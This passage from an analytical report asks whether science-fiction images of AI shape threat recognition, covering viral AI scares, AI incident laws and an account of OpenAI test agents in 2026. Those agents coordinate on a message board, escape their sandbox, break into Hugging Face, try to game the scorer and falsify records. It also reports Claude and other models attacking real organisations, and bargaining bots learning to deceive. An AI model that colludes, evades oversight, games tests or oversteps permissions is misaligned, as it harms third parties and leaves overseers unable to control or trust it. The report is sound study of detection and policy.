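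## Does the fictional picture cause false alarms?

If people recognise threats by matching them to a stored picture, they should raise false alarms over harmless things that resemble it, as well as miss real threats that don't.

Three widely shared stories look like false alarms caused by the fictional picture: Facebook's negotiating chatbots in 2017, an American military drone that supposedly killed its operator in 2023, and a social network for AI agents in 2026. Each time, frightening reports went beyond the facts, and people described the events in science fiction terms. But only the drone story closely resembles the fictional picture, and all three were strange enough to spread without the influence of films.

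### Counting the mistakes

In an example with invented figures, a security team reviews 1,000 odd events involving AI, of which 10 are real threats and 990 are harmless. The team flags whatever fits the fictional archetype, which includes two of the real threats and 5% of the harmless events. It therefore flags about 52 events, only 2 of them real threats, and misses the other 8 threats.

Now suppose the team ignores appearances and flags any software that exceeds its permissions, for instance by using a password nobody gave it. Say this rule catches 8 of the 10 threats and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless events, because ordinary programs also exceed their permissions when set up badly.

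| Rule | Events flagged | Real threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the picture | about 52 | 2 | 8 | about 50 | 0.8 |
| Exceeds its permissions | about 28 | 8 | 2 | about 20 | 2.9 |

The second rule does better because the invented figures are based on the assumption that behaviour is a better guide than looks. Most alarms are false under both rules because real threats are so rare, and this result depends little on that assumption. We would therefore expect a few famous false alarms even from people using a sensible rule. To blame the fictional picture, we would have to show that harmless events that fit it cause more alarm than equally harmless events that don't.

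### Two chatbots and a private language

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) described chatbots built at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own hidden values for the items, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then let them improve through practice, with points as the reward.

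Nothing in the reward favoured good English, so when both bots learned at once, their messages drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Lewis and colleagues, who mentioned the drift only in passing, dealt with it by letting only one bot learn at a time and training on the human examples again after every four practice updates.

The alarm came six weeks later. According to a timeline by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, a technology magazine described the drift on 14 July, and stories about Facebook shutting down its AI spread from 30 July to 1 August. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including the *Sun*'s question "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian broadcaster's "artificial intelligence emergency". In IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking*,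 the robotics professor Kevin Warwick warned that such a bot could be lethal if it could act physically, particularly in the military, though Facebook's two programs could only exchange text about hats.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible on 31 July. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The reports were partly true, because the researchers had stopped some runs and changed the settings, as they would after any disappointing result. Fact-checkers and the technology press published the correction, but Facebook had not issued its own statement when BOOM wrote its account. Nobody seems to have counted how many readers saw the scare and how many saw the correction.

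The same research contained something closer to a real concern. Some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". An AFP report from June, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), called this "sneaky" but did not discuss it further. The trick was harmless in a bargaining game, and people use it too, but a reviewer who looked at behaviour would have found it more interesting than the broken English.

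### The drone that killed nobody

The second story came from someone who seemed to be in a position to know, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In May 2023 he spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's report of his talk, which The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes at length, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator said no, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for that, so it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

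In its own report, the society described the example as "seemingly plucked from a science fiction thriller". Vice published it under a headline about a rogue drone, and according to Channel 4 the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

Hamilton corrected his account the next day, 2 June, telling the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Navy Times (2023) carried an Air Force spokesperson's statement that the service had run no such simulation. Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from, or check every simulation the Air Force and its partners might have run, but it found no evidence that the incident had happened as described (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

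After Vice rewrote its headline, a screenshot of the old one remained in the Instagram post checked by Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023). Another post shared after the denial read "Literally, Skynet", according to Dunya News' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical*. A few weeks later, Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* described the correction as "largely ignored". That is an impression rather than a count, and several news outlets did report the retraction.

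Readers who believed the story had better reasons than having seen a film. Hamilton, a colonel responsible for testing military AI, had reportedly said that it had happened in his own service. The story also described a real type of misalignment, in which a badly chosen reward makes the person in charge an obstacle. Hamilton said the outcome was plausible even without running the experiment. The alarm was therefore much less mistaken about the kind of danger than about the event.

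The story's details still gave reasons for doubt. The War Zone asked whether a drone that needed permission for each strike had been able to rewrite its own rules, and why its designers would rely on deducting points to deter attacks on friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks altogether. Someone who noticed only that the story resembled *The Terminator* would have had no reason to ask either question.

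### Who wrote Moltbook's manifestos?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents were apparently debating their own consciousness, inventing a secret language, declaring humanity obsolete and founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress escapes human control. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, said it was one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

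The correction began almost at once. Roytburg (2026) reported on 2 February that the security firm Wiz had found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. Anyone who exploited the site's unsecured database could also post as any agent. According to Euronews (2026), the man behind one of the most popular posts, a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans", said he had been pretending to be a language model for fun. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute linked two other viral posts to people marketing AI messaging apps, as Complex reports. The institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, so worry about AI evidently did not stop him from recognising a false alarm.

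These cases show that people wrote some of the famous posts. To estimate how many, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of 226,938 posts. The agents ran on software that wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. A person who prompts an agent makes the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

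CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Three gaps of six minutes followed by one of two days give about 2. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

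Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. The first to post anti-human content had a CoV of 0.88, in the middle range. Anti-human posts made up 0.43% of all posts before a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, and 0.06% after it came back. Li thinks the posts largely disappeared because people had to log their agents in again before they could resume prompting them.

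This method has weaknesses:

- More than four-fifths of the 55,932 agents posted too rarely to classify.
- An agent can post irregularly because its computer fails, and an agent with perfect timing may be following its owner's instructions to preach revolution.
- Li's main check on the method is the restart. Irregular accounts were 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, which Li explains by the need for owners to log their agents in again. But Li also reports an unusually high share of autonomous accounts in the days after the restart, and explains it by saying that scheduled agents needed no new set-up. Both explanations cannot be right.

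*Humans on Moltbook*, by Propensity Labs, used a different method and got a similar result. It judged the 1,000 most popular posts by their writing style, relying mostly on an AI model's opinion, and rated two-thirds of them as probably human. It gave the same rating to 54 (58%) of the 93 posts it had flagged as power-seeking, a slightly lower share. Style is a poor guide to authorship, since people can ask an AI to write their posts and an AI can imitate a person.

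People therefore probably wrote or prompted more than half of the alarming text, but agents may have produced a large minority of it. Neither method can determine who wrote a particular post. Even a manifesto that an agent wrote without human prompting would reveal little about the agent's goals. Language models learn from human writing, including science fiction, so an agent that posts as an AI among AIs may repeat a film villain's lines for much the same reason as a person who is joking.

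Moltbook also had real but less dramatic hazards. Its database was open, and Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that 2.6% of the content contained instructions designed to hijack any agent that read it. Journalists covered the database, so the manifestos did not hide everything else.

### Fiction or novelty?

The table scores the three stories as people first heard them, using the same rules as for the ten fictional machines.

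| Story as first reported | Body | Hostile | Human-like | Single | Open revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| The Air Force drone | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moltbook | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

People raised alarms over chatbots and Moltbook, so their alarms aren't limited to machines that look like the archetype. On Moltbook they were frightened by thousands of bodiless agents with no leader, which under the hypothesis they should be slow to fear. But they were reacting to text in which agents announced their intentions, and agents that quietly copied files would have produced no such text to screenshot and share.

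The 2017 chatbot story resembles a science fiction plot more than a fictional picture of AI. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American and Soviet computers develop a language that their makers cannot read, and the two governments cut the connection. News coverage of the chatbots mentioned Skynet and Frankenstein, so probably few readers had that film in mind. But a more general plot, in which machines get out of control and people shut them down, would be enough to cause a false alarm.

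The rival explanation is that any odd story about AI spreads, whether or not it resembles fiction. Moltbook offers a rough comparison. Before the shutdown, Crustafarianism made up 0.51% of posts and anti-human content made up 0.43%. Both became famous, even though no well-known film features a lobster-themed robot religion. A cryptocurrency linked to the site also rose by 1,800%, and greed explains that rise better than fear does.

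The timing of the Facebook scare supports the same conclusion. The facts had been public for two weeks when the alarm began, and during those weeks Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had quarrelled publicly over whether AI was dangerous. The quarrel gave editors a reason to run the story. It may also have reminded them of Skynet, so the two explanations overlap. Stories about AI have long exaggerated the programs they describe, as *If software is narrative* argues about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

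Three episodes are not enough to decide between these explanations, especially since all three are famous because they spread and sounded like science fiction. A fair test would start with a random sample of AI news stories. One group of readers would rate how strange each story is, and another would rate how much it resembles a film. Researchers would then check whether resemblance predicts how widely a story spreads after controlling for strangeness.

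No government or company is known to have treated the chatbots, the drone or the manifestos as an actual attack, and Moltbook went offline because of security problems, not because of the alarm. The false alarms were among the public and the press, whereas the archetype hypothesis is mainly about institutions.

### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

False alarms would matter more if they taught people to dismiss accurate warnings. The best evidence on this comes from tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service records which of its tornado warnings come true. About three-quarters of them turn out to be false alarms.

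In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed residents within a month of severe weather about what they had done when the warning came. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The estimate implies that a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher goes with about 18% lower odds of acting. The researchers urged "significant caution" because this is a correlation and many earlier studies, including some of hurricanes and floods, had found no such effect. Two other tornado studies point in the same direction. Simmons and Sutter link high false-alarm ratios to more deaths and injuries. *False Alarms and Missed Events*, by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), considers both false alarms and missed tornadoes, since either could damage trust.

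Residents did not seem to know how often the warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The official false alarm ratio predicted whether residents acted, but their own impressions of how common false alarms were did not.

The comparison with AI is loose because tornado warnings come from one agency, concern one hazard and arrive many times a year, whereas the three AI stories came from different sources over nine years. Nobody has measured whether people who believed the drone or Moltbook stories took later reports less seriously, although a real case followed within months, when agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If AI scares affect people as tornado warnings seem to, asking people whether they are tired of them would not reveal the damage,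 and researchers would have to observe what people do when an accurate report arrives.

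## Were the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 recognised in time?

The agents were not recognised in time. About six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff saw some of the company's agents reaching the internet without permission. In late June they traced a security alert to agents that had built themselves a message board, and the tests continued after both discoveries.

The break-in is the closest thing to a real test of the archetype hypothesis, because diffuse agents did serious damage and the companies have published a dated record of who noticed what. The record partly supports the hypothesis, since people do seem to have fitted the agents into categories they already had. But those categories were a test run, a software fault and a human hacker, none of which came from films about robots.

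### What happened and who knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models can hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. To prove that the attack worked, the agent has to retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible.

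OpenAI switched off many of the safeguards in the models its customers use, to see what the models could do without them. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but the agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents used this server first as a message board and then to get out of the sandbox.

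| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking for it. Others found the note and added their own. | Nobody is known to have noticed. |
| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet. | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. |
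| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the server. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic made the server crash. | Responders found that someone had taken over the server. They rebuilt it and blocked the routes they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
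| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. | OpenAI did not notice. |
| 9–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detected an intruder and cut off its access on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19–21 July | Agents broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems. | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the connection on 20 July. It told the public on 21 July. |

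On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files their own agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that the passwords matched the stolen ones.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the size of the group public on 26 August. METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

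Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. These figures are approximate because the records were so long that the investigators used AI models, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read much of them.

### What an investigator got wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five things that had surprised her.

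- **Scale.** She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, that one agent had launched several helpers, or that OpenAI had designed the test for groups. In fact, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had formed large teams.
- **Messages.** She had heard that agents left each other notes and took this for a garbled report of something minor. She found several active message boards.
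- **Motive.** She had thought the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks.
- **Cooperation.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.
- **Concealment.** Agents worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they held back from submitting flags this way because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never built the check they expected.

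OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the motive more simply, as cheating by finding solutions online. Each account may be true of different agents. METR's account is more detailed and draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

Cotra's mistakes were all underestimates. She expected fewer agents, less cooperation and less deception than she found. Her expectations probably came from the best-known earlier cases of AI systems cheating on tests, in which single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. Those cases misled her about a larger one. Her mistakes also fit the idea that stories teach people to look for a single villain, but that explanation is less likely. Cotra studies AI risk for a living, so expertise evidently does not prevent this kind of error.

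### How the agents compare with the fictional archetype

The table scores the agents by the rules used earlier for fictional machines.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Body | No | They were programs running in data centres. |
| Hostile | No | The damage was a by-product of trying to pass a test. |
| Human-like | Partly | They had no face or voice, but some of their reasoning reads like a person's. |
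| Single | No | About 1,200 agents used the board, and several of them acted as coordinators. |
| Open revolt | Partly | They attacked other people's computers without announcing it. |

The agents have no "yes" scores, and of the ten fictional machines scored earlier, only Samantha in *Her* also has none. If people recognise AI threats by their resemblance to the fictional archetype, these agents should have been about as hard to recognise as an AI can be.

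Evidence from Hugging Face, the victim, supports the score for hostility. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The article also suggests that the AI did not know it was hacking, but METR's later evidence contradicts this. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the other agents.

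The score for "single" does not reflect how far some agents led the others, which is closer to fiction. One early organiser sent roughly 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. Other coordinators became more important once the attack on Hugging Face began. The group therefore had leaders and a shared aim, but stopping any one agent would not have ended it.

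### "Skynet Day"

On 26 July the Associated Press published a story about "Skynet Day", a name for 22 July 2026. The story, which SecurityWeek republished as *For Some, So-Called ‘Skynet Day’ Came too Close to Sci-Fi*, compares the break-in with Skynet, HAL and the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park*.

The agents did nothing notable on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for nine days, and the first note on the message board was ten weeks old. In the Terminator films, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August and then attacks. The real incident had no such turning point. It grew out of a request for a missing file, and each step looked only slightly worse than the one before.

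Some later records repeat the mistake. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, dates the break-in itself to 22 July and attributes it to one "rogue OpenAI system". The AP story also describes a single escaped model. Film plots may have encouraged this description, but the reporters could not have known about the 1,200 agents because METR's count came a month later.

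The AP story is more careful than its nickname suggests. It describes a software attack, includes no robots in the real events, and concedes that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". It also quotes a Reddit user who gave the name Skynet to Lavender, the Israeli target-selection software. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the attack the plot of the second Terminator film, and another corrected this to the third. The third film fits better because its Skynet turns out to be software spread over ordinary computers, with no central machine to destroy.

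People who know *The Terminator* can therefore apply it to a threat without a body, but they did so after a company had told them that AI was responsible. Naming a threat after the event is much easier than spotting it in server records, and the nickname appeared too late to affect anything OpenAI did in May or June.

### Why nobody stopped the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". These are different mistakes, and OpenAI made both. In addition, people who knew about the agents' behaviour did not get the information to those who could have stopped it.

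Some of the activity went unseen because nobody was watching. OpenAI had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research tests. OpenAI found no evidence that its own agents were behind the July break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. The alert that prompted its investigation concerned its own systems and gave no sign of a link to Hugging Face. This loosely resembles the first level of naivety, in which prey do not recognise a predator, though naive prey at least see the predator before failing to recognise the danger.

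On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff then advised against stopping the run. OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but tracing the alert to a hacking test may have reassured the staff. People who receive such an alert want to know whether there is an intruder, and learning that the activity came from their own test could seem to settle the matter. Agents in such a test are supposed to scan networks and look for weaknesses, so their behaviour may have seemed normal.

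If so, this was a misclassification, and close to what the archetype hypothesis predicts, since people mistook misaligned agents for routine activity. It also partly answers whether a company would have missed an equally quiet human hacker. Responders who traced the same activity to an unknown person would probably have stopped it. But besides lacking a body, the agents differed from that person because OpenAI had put them there and asked them to hack. A human security tester who went beyond the agreed limits might have been treated as leniently.

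People may also have underestimated what the agents could do. According to Forlini, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that models are now capable in so many ways that people can lose track of how good they are at any one.

The events of early July fit the second level of naivety, in which prey recognise the danger but respond in the wrong way. Responders now knew that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' passwords, blocked the weak points and reported a flaw to the software's maker. These steps were sensible for a faulty server, but the tests resumed on 7 July with agents that had learned during training to look for ways around such barriers. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, one of them was on the internet again.

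Poor communication was part of the problem. The responders in June had known about the message board, yet in July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that it existed or what it meant. An internal team had also seen forbidden internet access in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May", which treats that team's observation as the company's knowledge. The levels of naivety do not cover this failure, because they describe an animal that both sees the predator and decides whether to run. In a company, different people do these things, so the warning has to be passed between them.

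On 19 July OpenAI failed at the third level, in which the right response comes too late. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for that tool.

OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It now plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must report and who may halt a test. Under its new rule for the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In signal detection terms, this makes OpenAI more willing to raise the alarm but does not make its staff better at telling bad agents from good ones. The company will probably interrupt more harmless tests, which seems a minor drawback after what happened in July.

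This account of the missed signs comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR had agreed not to examine how the company detected and investigated the incident. OpenAI has reason to choose its words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general has sent it a subpoena. The company also hasn't finished reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

Hugging Face found the attack through anomaly detection, which looks for departures from a system's usual activity. Its software gathers security records, and a language model separates the important signals from routine activity. Several signals that appeared together revealed the break-in. The method doesn't depend on assumptions about who the attacker is, so it works as well on a group of programs as on a human hacker.

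The attack was recognised too late to prevent serious damage. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of source code, with much of this happening over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that they had not always done so before. The attack was already fading by the time the company shut the intruder out. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, had ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

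Anomaly detection does not explain why Hugging Face did better than OpenAI either, because OpenAI's automatic tools had also raised alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Staff at both companies had to judge whether the unusual activity was dangerous. This was easier at Hugging Face, because a stranger running code on its servers has no innocent explanation. OpenAI's agents had permission to be on its network, so staff had to decide whether they had gone too far.

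Hugging Face also ran into an automated false alarm. Its staff wanted a language model to read more than 17,000 recorded actions so they could reconstruct the attack. They first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work. The filters reacted to what the text looked like and could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers.

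### Break-ins at other companies

OpenAI's announcement led other companies to search their own records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its search on 23 July and found three break-ins by the next day. In each, a hacking test meant to be isolated from the internet was connected to it by mistake, and Claude attacked real organisations. Google and Meta later confirmed similar cases. All these tests involved the same outside testing company, Irregular.

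| Company | Break-ins | How it found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January 2026 | By searching old records in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | One | Probably from Irregular, in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three, in May 2026 | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

None of the three is known to have noticed at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims it had reached had not noticed either, and monitoring the test records as they came in would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed the January case. Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

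The evidence for Meta is weaker. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) gives the date of the announcement and the cause, a configuration error, but not when Meta learned of the break-in. The estimate in the table is based on *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), which quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, so the warnings to Google and Meta may well have resulted from that search, and therefore indirectly from Hugging Face's detection software.

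Google knew about its cases for about seven weeks and confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes the newspaper's account of Google's reason for staying silent: the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it established that the companies were real. The model therefore recognised the problem about two months before Google did. Google's silence was a decision about disclosure and had nothing to do with recognising a threat.

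Anthropic's cases each involved one agent working alone, while OpenAI's involved hundreds. Anthropic's January case took about seven months to discover, whereas OpenAI's agents had set off alerts and crashed a server within weeks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were slower to notice a threat without a single villain. Large groups of agents cause more disturbance. The comparison is rough because the companies monitored their tests differently, but it suggests that how soon agents are noticed depends more on how much disturbance they cause than on how many there are.

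In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation on 9 September, after re-running the most worrying case, in which a model called Mythos 5 published malicious software, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. One of its new monitoring tools would have missed this case because, based on the model's reasoning, it would also have classified the attack as a simulation.

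Outsiders sometimes recognised the harm without knowing that an AI was behind it. Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package to a public software library, which removed it automatically after about an hour. Willison describes a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in late July, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created a second account to vouch for it. Someone read the code and warned publicly that it was malware.

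Other traces went unnoticed for months. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis since May, and in October the Wikimedia Foundation found that some had edited Wikipedia's practice pages. Those pages are for trying things out, so a strange edit there would worry few people.

### Did fiction play a part?

No official report or major press account blames science fiction for the missed signs. The closest is a photo caption, AP's *Skynet Day* (2026), but its remark that "popular culture influences how people think" is general and unrelated to OpenAI's decisions.

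This silence is weak evidence, since companies investigate servers and procedures after a break-in and do not ask whether films shaped their staff's expectations. Statements from the companies about what people expected are more useful. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said that when people talk about a cyberattack, "we think about nation states, we think about hacker groups", and not about a company like OpenAI. OpenAI similarly concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. In both cases, the expectation that hindered recognition was of a human attacker, and it came from decades of real attacks.

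Hugging Face recognised on its own that it was dealing with AI agents. It wrote on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting, so its staff already had a category that fitted. They still assumed that a person had chosen to attack them, and wondered whether that person had used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or one that anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong, because no person had planned the attack.

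Fiction may have had more influence on the later discussion. Tuquero reports that the comparisons with Skynet came with questions about whether AI agents are now conscious. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called that debate "a big distraction" from practical solutions.

The agents of 2026 were also relatively easy to catch, because they made little effort to hide from people. They falsified records to deceive the automatic scorer. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, and as far as it could tell, every case was a small test. Cotra thinks that similar agents could have hidden much better if they had been trying to deceive human investigators, and that a later group might do so.

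## Do AI laws describe the right kind of threat?

The laws on the most powerful AI models in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do not describe the robots of fiction. None of them requires a dangerous AI to have a body, look human or mean harm. Even so, California officials concluded that their law did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, and the European rules may not have required a report either. The American definitions mostly count an incident only if somebody gets hurt, and the European duties apply to models on the market. Both limits resemble those in ordinary safety law and do not appear to come from science fiction.

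### What the laws count as an incident

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state. In the full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, that term covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or bodily injury results.
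- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

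The same four events appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay.

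A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out how a company can meet that duty. The code, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents. Companies that follow the code must also assess the risk of "loss of control", defined as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

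The table shows whether each definition requires the features of the fictional archetype, or an injury, or a released model.

| Definition | Body | Hostile intent | Human likeness | Physical injury | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | No | No, though one of the four events involves deception | No | For two of the four events; a third needs mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage | No |
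| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | No | No | No | No, serious damage to property is enough | Probably, for general-purpose models |
| Reportable incident (EU code) | No | No | No | No, a serious cyberattack is enough | Disputed |
| Loss of control (EU code) | No | No | No | No | No |

A few phrases come closer to fiction. The American laws compare a model's conduct to human crimes such as murder and theft, which require a certain state of mind, but none of the three laws explains how to judge a model's state of mind. The code refers to "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", but only when it defines the insider threats that a company's security should withstand. It defines deception by its result, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so nobody has to establish what a model wanted.

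The code also comes closest to describing diffuse agents. Its list of risk sources includes a tendency to collude with other AI models, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

### Applying the definitions to the break-in

California's law was in force in July and covers a frontier model from the time a developer trains it, so it does not matter whether OpenAI had released the model. The rest of this section assumes that OpenAI's models were above the training threshold.

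Three of the four events are easy to rule out. Nobody has reported that the agents took a frontier model's weights. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which are both behaviors that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

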